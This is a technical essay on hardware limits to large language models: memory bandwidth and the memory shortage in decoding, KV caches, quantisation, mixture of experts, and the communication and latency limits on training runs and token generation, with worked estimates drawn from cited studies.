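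Prices were rising more slowly by the autumn, but buyers could not necessarily get more memory. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expected the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, told Fortune that the worst would last until mid-2027 and that supply was unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Memory sellers have an interest in predicting a long shortage. Howell also considers the opposite risk, that manufacturers will respond by building too much capacity.

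The shortage may already be affecting AI chips. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described designs for Rubin's successor with as little as 192 GB of memory, compared with Rubin's 288 GB. Nvidia's June datasheet listed a preliminary bandwidth of 22 TB per second for Rubin. Amir (2026) noticed in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had lowered the figure to 19.2 TB per second by the end of October. The arithmetic speed stayed the same, so the number of requests needed to balance the chip rose from 398 to 456. It has not been established that the shortage caused the bandwidth reduction.

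### Sharing each read among many users

Batching, or serving many users at once, is the most effective way to raise the arithmetic intensity of decoding. With B users, each parameter is used in 2B operations per read instead of 2. If the processor had to fetch only parameters, batching could solve the bandwidth problem completely.

But each user also has a KV cache. A transformer's attention works with two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, and the software stores these lists so that it needn't compute them again. For each new token, the processor reads through the user's entire cache. The cache for Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, has the following size at 16 bits and 4,096 tokens:

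$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.34 \text{ GB}$$

The size of the stored keys and values in bytes is the product of 2 lists (one of keys, one of values), 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers per key or value, the number of tokens, and 2 bytes per number. The table below applies this formula to the 8-bit model on a single Rubin chip, counting only the time to read memory.

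| Users | Parameters and caches to read | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 3.7 ms | 270 |
| 10 | 83 GB | 4.3 ms | 2,300 |
| 50 | 137 GB | 7.1 ms | 7,000 |
| 160 | 285 GB | 14.8 ms | 10,800 |

The first ten users barely slow generation. By 50 users, the processor spends about half its time reading caches, and at 160 the memory is full. Even with unlimited memory, total output could not exceed 14,300 tokens per second, because the processor would still have to read a 1.34 GB cache for every token. It would never reach the balance between arithmetic and memory reads that the simpler calculation puts at 456 users, and at 160 users its arithmetic units are busy less than 10% of the time. With 128,000 tokens of context, only five users fit, and together they get about 340 tokens per second.

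Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SLIM* when they ran Mistral-7B on a version of the H100 and increased the batch from 4 users to 258, with 512 tokens each. With 64 times as many users, attention did only 3.3 times as much arithmetic per second. At the largest batch, it used 92% of the memory bandwidth but did less than 6 trillion operations per second, on a chip capable of 989 trillion. Throughput improved little above a batch size of about 64.

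The intensity of attention stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 operations per byte throughout, as the model's design implies. Each two-byte number in Mistral's cache serves four attention heads, with a multiplication and an addition for each, so the processor does eight operations for every two bytes, or four per byte. Adding users increases operations and bytes in equal proportion, since no user can share another's cache. *TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the growing caches use up memory as well as bandwidth, so capacity can stop a provider from adding users before bandwidth does.

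### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation also reduces the number of bytes a processor has to fetch, by storing each number in fewer bits. In a simple version, the software divides the parameters into small groups, stores each parameter as one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits, and stores one scaling factor for each group. The processor reads the short codes and converts them back into ordinary numbers on the chip.

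Gholami and colleagues report that 4-bit parameters have little effect on accuracy and make models up to eight times smaller and faster. The eightfold figure is consistent with a 32-bit baseline, and the saving from today's usual 16 bits is at most fourfold. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 4-bit parameters would reduce the data read to 35 GB and the read time on Rubin to 1.8 ms. Rubin also does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, so reading and arithmetic would both take half as long as at 8 bits, and balancing them would still require 456 requests.

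Rounding the intermediate results is harder than rounding the parameters. Patel and Singh explain that in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few of these results are around a hundred times larger than the rest. A scale wide enough to include them leaves very few levels for the others. One can either keep the largest values at higher precision or rescale the parameters so that they absorb part of the difference.

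Developers can use quantisation to halve the number of bits per parameter only a few times. A 4-bit model has two halvings left before it reaches one bit, and Gholami and colleagues describe accuracy below 4 bits as an open research problem.

### Reading only part of the network

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router chooses a few subnetworks, or experts, for each token, and the processor needs only those. For each token, Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer and about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters.

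In *Cacheable by Design*, Suram (2026) tested this model on a home computer with too little memory to hold it, so most of the experts had to be read from disk at 2.4 GB per second. Reading the whole 134 GB 4-bit model for every token would have taken 56 seconds. One token's experts come to about 12 GB, which should take 5 seconds to read. Each token actually took 8 seconds from a cold start and a little over 2 seconds once the computer had warmed up. The roofline estimate was within about a factor of two of the measured times, and skipping the unused experts made the model many times faster.

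The saving shrinks when many users share the chip, because different texts use different experts. Eight simultaneous streams on Suram's computer produced only 1.5 times as many tokens as one. If the router chose at random, 32 users would together need 87% of the experts. Each expert would still serve only a sixteenth of the users, so a chip like Rubin would need about 7,300 users, rather than 456, to spend as much time on arithmetic as on reading parameters. All the experts also have to be in memory, even though most are idle at any moment.

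Suram tried to train routers to choose the same experts for neighbouring tokens, so that the computer could keep those experts in fast memory. In models of 137 million parameters, this reduced the number of experts the computer had to fetch by up to 60%, but it made the models' predictions 2% to 3% worse by a standard measure, exceeding the 1% limit Suram had set in advance.

### Smaller attention caches

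In the original transformer design, each attention head has its own keys and values. GPT-3 used this design, and Patel and Singh calculate that its cache for a 128,000-token text would take up 618 GB, much more than the 350 GB of the model itself. (GPT-3 could not actually read a text that long.)

Later models let several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 2 70B has 64 heads but only 8 sets, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Sharing also gets more use out of each byte, because several heads use the same number (four in Mistral). The Chinese company DeepSeek stores a compressed summary from which the model can recover the keys and values, which makes the cache about a tenth the size it was in the original design. According to Patel and Singh, the quality is comparable or better, whereas the most extreme form of sharing, with a single set for all heads,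 lowers quality somewhat.

These methods reduce the cache per token, but the total cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Even with sharing, the cache for a million tokens in Llama 2 70B would take up about 330 GB, more than the memory of a Rubin chip.

### FlashAttention

Attention also creates a large amount of temporary data while a model trains or reads a prompt. Each head gives every pair of tokens a score and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A text of 8,192 tokens produces 67 million scores per head. A model with 64 heads in each of 80 layers would produce 687 GB of scores at 16 bits, about ten times the size of its 8-bit parameters. On Rubin, writing them to memory and reading them back once would take 72 ms, longer than the 66 ms needed for the arithmetic on all the parameters.

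*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) explains that FlashAttention avoids this by working on small tiles and never storing the full set of scores. The weights depend on all the scores in a row, but the hardware processes only one tile at a time. It therefore keeps a running total and the largest score so far, and rescales its partial answer whenever a new tile contains a larger score. The result is the same as with the usual method, apart from rounding.

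This technique tripled training speed on GPT-2, according to Constantin. It helps much less in decoding, where each new token creates only one row of scores per head. Most of the data then comes from the KV cache, which the processor still has to read in full.

### A price on some workloads

These calculations do not imply a maximum size for a working network. The Hong–Kung bound is proven, but the minimum data movement it sets per operation does not increase with the size of the matrices. A dense model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many bytes and operations, and ten times as many chips can supply both, though delays between the chips are a separate problem. Constantin's forecast in effect assumed that data movement must grow in proportion to training computation. More fast memory and better tiling can reduce the data movement needed per operation, as FlashAttention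 did.

Gholami and colleagues warned that the growing gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth would soon make larger models very challenging to train. Hardware companies are nevertheless planning for them. Nvidia compares its chips on the hypothetical task of training a mixture of experts with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month. This is a sales projection rather than a completed run, but it would use about 140 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and 70 times as much data.

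For decoding, the memory wall is an engineering bottleneck that mainly affects price. The 2023 essay *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* estimates that a provider needs about 1,000 simultaneous users to keep its chips reasonably busy. If each person uses the service for ten minutes a day, that means at least 144,000 customers. Someone running a large model alone at a reasonable speed might pay a thousand times as much as a customer of a big provider. The essay assumed that each user's stored data would usually be much smaller than the model. This is no longer true with long contexts, so even the largest providers now pay for memory reads that each serve only one customer.

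The price of a token can still fall quickly. Nvidia reported in July 2026 that the cloud company CoreWeave had run the model DeepSeek-R1 on Rubin and got ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on the previous generation. Nvidia probably chose a benchmark that favors its product, but bandwidth per chip had grown less than threefold between the two generations, so bandwidth alone does not determine the price of a token.

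Stacking flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory cards, in the same way as HBM may also help, and Ma and Patterson recommend it. A stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for HBM, at the same bandwidth. Flash is slow to begin each read and wears out with repeated writing, so it suits the fixed parameters better than caches. In simulations by Ju and colleagues, chips that used flash with ordinary data layouts ran 1.6 to 6.7 times slower than a chip with HBM alone, but rearranging the parameters brought them to within 10% of its speed. Storing the parameters in flash would leave the HBM free for the caches of more users.

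Until manufacturers produce more memory, the shortage limits how many tokens the world's AI chips can generate and raises the price of those tokens. Models that write long chains of thought over long documents are affected most, because they combine large caches with many decoding steps. Developers may respond by using smaller models or letting them reason for less time. Either choice would limit what users can do with AI, even though larger networks would still learn more.

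## Communication and latency limits on large training runs

The thousands of chips in a large training run have to exchange data over links that are slower than their own memory, and even the shortest message takes time to arrive. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) made the most explicit quantitative argument that these constraints limit the size of training runs. For a three-month run on the hardware of the time, they calculated that utilisation would start to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Better links between chips could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Somewhat above 10³¹ FLOP, accumulated delays would prevent the run from finishing in three months, however many chips the developer used.

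### Four ways to divide the work

Developers can split a training run among chips in four ways, and each requires different messages.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | What it has to send |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Its gradients (the direction in which to adjust each parameter), once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of every weight matrix | Partial results, after every one or two matrix multiplications |
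| Pipeline parallelism | A few of the layers | The list of numbers for each token, when it moves on to another group's layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture of experts | The list of numbers for each token, on its way to an expert |

In data parallelism, all copies of the model must make the same update, so they first sum their gradients. If n chips each hold one number and all need the total, they must send at least 2(n − 1) messages, because no chip can compute the total until n − 1 messages have arrived, and each of the other n − 1 chips then needs at least one more. Each copy therefore receives about two numbers per parameter at every step.

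Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication, so developers usually keep it inside a single server. Eight H100s in one server can exchange 900 GB per second per chip, but only 100 GB per second with chips in other servers, according to *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024).

Pipeline parallelism needs little communication but can leave chips idle, because later layers have to wait for earlier ones. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into m microbatches that follow one another through the P stages of the pipeline. The idle share of the time is then

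$$\frac{P-1}{P-1+m}$$

With eight pipeline stages, chips are idle 88% of the time if the whole batch moves through at once, and 18% of the time if it is split into 32 microbatches. But smaller microbatches make each chip read its parameters from memory more often for the same amount of arithmetic. A newer schedule removes the idle time with only about twice as many microbatches as stages, by postponing part of the backward pass until a chip would otherwise be idle.

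Large runs combine several methods of dividing the work among chips. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, was trained on 4,096 chips, which held 64 copies of the model. Each copy was split into eight pipeline stages, and each stage was split among eight chips.

### Why smaller pieces need more traffic

The IJK multiplications needed to multiply an I × K matrix by a K × J matrix form a box of cells, like the cube in the proof about memory transfers. If many chips share the work, each gets a smaller box with sides I′, J′ and K′. A chip's arithmetic is proportional to the volume of its box, while the data it has to move is proportional to the areas of the faces. The traffic per operation is therefore proportional to

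$$\frac{1}{I'}+\frac{1}{J'}+\frac{1}{K'}$$

For a given volume, traffic per operation is lowest when the box is a cube. If 1,000 chips divide a box 10,000 cells on each side into cubes 1,000 cells on each side, the traffic per operation is ten times that of the whole box. If they divide it into slices 10 cells thick, it is 334 times as much. Data parallelism cuts the box along the batch dimension and tensor parallelism cuts it along the two dimensions of the weight matrix, so combining them gives pieces closer to a cube.

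Even with perfect cubes, using eight times as many chips doubles the traffic per operation. Developers can compensate by making the original box larger, with wider layers or a bigger batch. Adding layers or training steps doesn't help, because they have to run one after another.

### The critical batch size

When the batch is small, each training step gets only a noisy estimate of how to adjust the parameters, and doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed. Once the estimate is accurate, more text adds little. The critical batch size is the point at which the benefit starts to run out. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula that researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2018. To reach a given loss with a batch of B tokens, a run needs D tokens and S steps, where

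$$D = D_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

D_min and S_min are the smallest possible numbers of tokens and steps. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum of both. At ten times the critical batch size, it needs 11 times the minimum number of tokens and still takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps. Even unlimited chips therefore cannot reduce the number of steps below S_min with a given training method.

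### Where utilisation starts to fall

To stay busy, a chip needs pieces of work above a certain size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that the number of such pieces is proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters, divided by the number of layers. They expect batch size and depth to grow at similar rates, so a model with ten times as many parameters can keep about ten times as many chips busy. But it should also train on ten times as many tokens, so it needs 100 times the computation. As models grow, a developer who still has to finish the run in three months eventually needs more chips than the model can keep busy.

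They simulated many ways of dividing the work and recorded where utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. These are their results for dense models:

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 (2020) | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 (2022) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100, with the fast links of a single server throughout the cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
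| The same, with all delays a tenth as long | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The H100 does slightly worse than the A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network bandwidth. A simpler calculation in the paper gives a limit of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with fast links, so "about 10³⁰" is a rough figure.

Falling utilisation makes training more expensive but doesn't stop it, since additional chips still speed up the run. Developers could easily run out of money before additional chips stop helping. At rental prices from September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

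Erdil and Besiroglu used the same model to calculate the largest training run possible in 2012, when two GTX 580 graphics cards trained the image classifier AlexNet in under a week. They estimated a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, using 16 million cards that would have cost about $5 billion. That is at least 60 million times what AlexNet used. In 2024, the predicted limit for the H100 was only about 400 times the size of the largest known run. Developers had ignored the limit for a decade because their runs were so far below it, but they were approaching it quickly.

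### The latency wall

A run on D tokens with a batch of B tokens takes D/B steps. In each step, the data has to pass through L layers in order. If every layer causes an unavoidable delay t, the run takes at least

$$T \ge \frac{D}{B}\,L\,t$$

More chips cannot shorten this, because none of these delays can overlap.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count four matrix multiplications per layer in each step, two on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. They allow 9 microseconds for each. About half of that is the time an A100 takes to start and finish even a tiny multiplication, and the rest is for sending the result to other chips. The delay is 36 microseconds per layer, or 3.6 milliseconds per step for a model with 100 layers. About 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per batch, the batch size of GPT-3, the model can train on at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual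 20 tokens per parameter, that would correspond to a model with 430 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

These delays hardly matter for today's models. Even with a batch of only 4 million tokens, they would have accounted for about five hours of the 72 days Meta spent training Llama 3.1 405B.

With 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is

$$C = 120\left(\frac{B\,T}{20\,L\,t}\right)^2$$

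Because of the squared term, doubling the batch size quadruples the ceiling, as does halving the depth or the delay. Squaring also magnifies small errors in the assumptions, and the paper describes its estimate as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

Latency is harder to improve than bandwidth. A developer can buy more cables to carry more data, but this doesn't shorten the delay. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance since 2017. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology similar to today's may allow at most a tenfold reduction in latency, which would raise the ceiling on the size of training runs 100-fold.

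In its forecast for 2030, Epoch AI got a similar ceiling from very different assumptions. One of its examples uses a batch of 60 million tokens and a nine-month run, which should raise the ceiling enormously. But it also uses a deeper model and a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, because messages between servers pass through several switches. The resulting ceiling is 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The two estimates are close mainly because these differences cancel out, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

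### How large batches can be

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe two ways past the wall: using larger batches and making models wider with fewer layers. They conjectured that the critical batch size grows only as the sixth root of training computation, and noted that the question had received very little attention for its importance. Several groups have since measured this growth rate.

Bergsma and colleagues trained models of up to 3.3 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and did not depend on model size. In 2024, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues had found nearly the same exponent, 0.47, with a different training set-up. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of steps needed to reach a target loss changes with the amount of data but hardly at all with model size. If the square-root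 rule holds, a run on 100 times as many tokens needs only ten times as many steps.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at various batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. This size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They also found that the older method of estimating the critical batch size, from the noise in the gradients, gave values several orders of magnitude too low. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had based their conjecture on the theory behind that method.

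The paper's 4 million tokens and 100 layers represent a ratio that should stay about the same as models grow, so replacing only the 4 million with 17 million in the formula does not show that the ceiling is 18 times higher. From the models in the Chinchilla study, the paper estimates that the number of layers grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. By that estimate, a model with 430 trillion parameters would have almost 800 layers. The table applies this rule to three possible batch sizes, still with a three-month run and 9 microseconds per multiplication.

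| Batch size | Layers in the largest model | Latency wall |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million tokens, as in the OLMo experiments | 690 | 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 100 million tokens | 1,000 | 10³² FLOP |
| Growing with the data, as Zhang and colleagues found | 2,100 | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |

The ceiling therefore depends mostly on whether the critical batch size keeps growing. The last row extrapolates a rule from small models to a run on 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens, so it shows how uncertain the ceiling is and is not a forecast. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether the levelling off they saw was compatible with the square-root rule.

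Epoch AI calculated that under the same rule, utilisation would fall at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than the minimum, while Bergsma and colleagues define it as the size at which the run needs twice the minimum. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) points out that researchers often just look for a bend in a graph of steps against batch size, although returns may already be diminishing before the bend.

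### Training methods for large batches

The critical batch size also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Bergsma and colleagues made their measurements with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which rescales the update to each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat each weight matrix as a whole. Muon, for example, adjusts each update so that a few strong directions in the matrix do not dominate it.

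Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia tested Muon and SOAP on mixture-of-experts models in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). With a 30-billion-parameter model, both optimisers still trained well at 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW got worse as batches grew. A 72-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with Muon and 50 million tokens per batch than with AdamW and 25 million. Its average score was also higher on coding tests (63 against 59) but lower in mathematics (81 against 84). These runs were small, at up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, but their batches were far larger than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed for runs of that size.

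Dense models may tolerate large batches less well than mixture-of-experts models. In a mixture of experts that uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert processes on average only 1/32 of the batch, and the experts usually contain over 90% of the parameters. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) did test a dense model, with 320 million parameters, and found that Muon's critical batch size was similar to or larger than AdamW's.

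In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) investigated the best performance that second-order methods could achieve. They used the Gauss–Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss and is normally too computationally demanding for large networks. In a 150-million-parameter model, AdamW gained little from batches above 4 million tokens and Muon and SOAP gained little above 12 million, but Gauss–Newton was still improving at 40 million. With very large batches, it reached the target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP.

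This doesn't yet get around the latency wall, because each Gauss–Newton step contained a long series of ordinary Muon updates that had to run in order on a simplified version of the model. At 240 million tokens per batch, each step contained about 1,800 of these inner updates. Abreu and colleagues present the result as a target for methods that need less computation. To help with latency, such a method would also have to avoid the long sequence of inner updates.

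A simpler way to use larger batches is to wait until the model can benefit from them. Merrill and colleagues started a 1-billion-parameter run with small batches and doubled the batch size twice during training. This took 43% fewer steps than the original run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

### Fewer layers

Reducing depth would help as much as increasing the batch size. If models could keep growing without more layers, the latency wall would come at a scale many orders of magnitude larger. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance a shallower model would lose. The Chinchilla study used deeper networks for larger models without testing whether that was best. A shallow model also does fewer sequential steps for each token, so it may need to write out more of its reasoning.

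Training a large model on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter would also reduce the number of steps, but the loss would be higher for the same amount of computation. Developers usually do the opposite and train smaller models on more tokens. With a fixed batch size, this requires more steps and so lowers the limit on the size of a training run. But Bergsma and colleagues point out that more tokens also allow a larger batch, and that each step takes less time in a small model. When they compared training time with computation, a small model trained on more tokens was sometimes the better choice.

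### Faster links and longer runs

The prediction for the H100 assumed fast links among only eight chips. Nvidia's next generation included a system that connects 72 chips this way, and Google can connect up to 9,216 of its Ironwood chips, announced in 2025, through dedicated links. Larger groups make tensor parallelism practical across more chips, which should postpone the fall in utilisation. In the simulations, extending the fast links to the whole cluster postponed it by a factor of 20. Larger groups have much less effect on the latency wall, because a message still takes several microseconds.

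Developers can also train for longer than three months. In the simple formula, the ceiling is nine times as high for a nine-month run and 16 times as high for a one-year run. Epoch AI found that the training runs of notable models had become about 20% longer each year since 2010. It doubted that runs would exceed a year, because a developer that waits that long misses out on better chips and methods. So longer runs can raise the ceiling by roughly a factor of ten, much less than larger batches might.

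### Training across data centres

The largest runs may need more electricity than any single site can supply, so developers may have to spread them over several. Data parallelism suits this best because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per step. Google reported that it had trained Gemini Ultra, released in early 2024, across multiple data centres.

Epoch AI considered a loop of optical fibre 11,000 km long connecting data centres across the United States. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around it, and combining the gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Even at this distance, the delay between sites would not be the tightest limit.

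Bandwidth between sites is more of a problem, but a developer can buy more of it. For a model with 16 trillion 8-bit parameters, combining the gradients through a single 51-terabit-per-second switch would take about 5 seconds per step and limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected that using many switches and fibres in parallel would make connections 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, enough for between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It considered the cost of these connections modest compared with that of the run.

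Sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their copies. In tests with eight copies of a small model, this reduced communication 500-fold without making the result worse. But each site must still run its steps in order, layer by layer, so the method reduces bandwidth use but doesn't remove the delays behind the latency wall.

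### Reinforcement learning

The latency wall applies to pretraining, where the text already exists and every step updates the whole model. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can go into generating answers, and thousands of copies of the model can do this at once without communicating with each other. Each copy only has to return its finished answers and occasionally receive new parameters, so the copies can be in different data centres. A developer can therefore spend much more computation on generating answers without adding training steps.

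When a model trains on its own answers, the time it takes to write them limits how often it can be updated. At 100 tokens per second, a 100,000-token answer takes about 17 minutes. If training waited for such answers before every update, three months would allow only about 7,800 updates. Developers can reduce the waiting by letting copies of the model keep writing with slightly outdated parameters, although answers from an old version are less useful for improving the new one.

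### When the first threshold is due

In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the point of falling utilisation, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, in about three years, around 2027. Their own figures suggest it would take about four years, given that the largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assuming growth of four to five times a year. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

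No developer has publicly confirmed a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but companies now disclose so little about training that outsiders might not know of one. A published total that included reinforcement learning would not settle the question either, because the prediction was about a single pretraining run. The clearest evidence would be how utilisation changes as developers move to larger clusters. Meta reported about 40% utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B, but that run was 500 times smaller than the predicted threshold.

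## Inference latency and token-by-token generation

The delays between chips that could eventually limit training runs already slow down finished models. A language model cannot start a token until it has finished the one before, so the time it takes to write an answer grows in proportion to the answer's length, as *Optimus* (2026) notes. Larger models have more parameters to read and more layers to run for each token, and reasoning models write many more tokens. The argument is that if both trends continue, models will become too slow to use, and too slow to train by reinforcement learning because they have to write answers before they can learn from them.

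Generation speeds in 2026 already differ widely. Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on Cerebras's website, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can write up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That ratio implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5. At these speeds, a 100,000-token answer would take just over 2 minutes with Sol and about 24 minutes with Fable 5.

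### The minimum time per token

A provider can speed up a model with tensor parallelism, which lets each chip read only its own share of every weight matrix. But several times per layer, the chips have to combine their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce before any of them can continue. With few users, the arithmetic takes less time than the reading, and the time per token is roughly

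$$T = \frac{M}{nW} + L\,r\,t$$

where M is the number of bytes to read per token, n the number of chips, W the memory bandwidth of each, L the number of layers, r the number of all-reduces per layer and t the delay for each one.

More chips shrink the first term but increase the second, because t grows with n. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, estimates t at about 2(√n − 1) microseconds. If the provider cuts the matrices along both dimensions, only about √n chips take part in each all-reduce. Their messages travel twice around a ring, at about 1 microsecond per hop. The table applies this to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, running at 16 bits on H100s with four all-reduces per layer.

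| Chips | Reading parameters | Waiting for other chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, the extra waiting takes more time than the faster reading saves. Other network layouts make the delay grow more slowly, but they don't remove it.

If the provider always uses the best number of chips, the minimum time for a large model is approximately

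$$T_{\min} \approx 3\,(L\,r\,h)^{2/3}\left(\frac{M}{W}\right)^{1/3}$$

where h is the delay per hop. Doubling the bandwidth therefore reduces the time per token by only 21%, while halving the delay reduces it by 37%.

The formula also implies that the minimum time per token grows as the square root of model size, if the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of parameters, as Erdil assumes. A dense model 100 times as large would take ten times as long per token on the same kind of chip. Google's 2022 measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the largest model took eight times as long as the smallest with 68 times as many parameters.

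Newer chips do not necessarily have shorter communication delays. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, measured 2.54 microseconds for a very small all-reduce on H100s and 3.33 on the newer B300. In one workload, all-reduces took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds per token. Much of the delay comes from chips checking that the others are ready. Wang and colleagues attached the evidence of readiness to the data, which removed the need for separate checks and cut the time per token by 1.7% to 6.8%.

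In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2025 Nvidia study, Davies, Crago and colleagues calculated how fast generation could become if software added no overhead. On 128 chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Llama 3.1 405B could generate 776 tokens per second for one user. They assumed three all-reduces per layer at 1.5 microseconds each, or 0.57 milliseconds per token over 126 layers. Those delays would limit the model to about 1,760 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory. Faster memory and shorter delays together could bring large models to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second, but they concluded that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

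Erdil's more detailed model gives a maximum of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, even with a second, smaller model assisting. Erdil's estimate includes about 7 microseconds to start each all-reduce and 4 to start each matrix multiplication. Much of the gap between the two studies' results therefore comes from overheads that engineers may be able to reduce.

### Speed for one user and cost per token

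Providers rarely run models at top speed because it is expensive. Serving many users at once lets them share each read of the parameters, but each user waits longer for every token. Davies and colleagues calculated that, for Llama 3 70B with short prompts, lowering the speed for each user from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second would let the system generate nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

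Erdil finds that delays make speed much more expensive than it would otherwise be. Without them, a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token, even when data movement is the bottleneck. This is because, as in training, using eight times as many chips only doubles the total data they have to move.

Erdil calculates that, if an H100 rents for $2 per hour, a provider could run Llama 3.1 405B for 58 users on eight chips for $1.31 per million tokens. Each user would get 61 tokens per second, half the maximum speed. To match what providers were offering in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed.

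People read only about 4 to 7 tokens per second, according to *SiFAR* (2026), so faster generation soon stops being useful in an ordinary chat. Speed matters more for agents, which may take hundreds of steps before a person reads anything, and for reasoning models, whose users wait for the final answer.

In reinforcement learning, a developer can generate more answers in the same time by letting each one take longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that four A100s running a 70-billion-parameter model could generate one 512-token answer in 9 seconds, or 128 in 45 seconds. The speed of each answer matters more if training has to wait for 100,000-token answers before each update. Generating each answer at 750 tokens per second instead of 100 would raise the number of updates possible in three months from about 7,800 to about 59,000.

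### Speculative decoding

A language model normally generates one token per pass, but it can check several at once. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses this to speed up generation without changing the model. A small, fast draft model generates the next few tokens, and the large model processes them together, calculating the probability it would have given each one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token and discards the rest. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. Every pass therefore produces at least one token.

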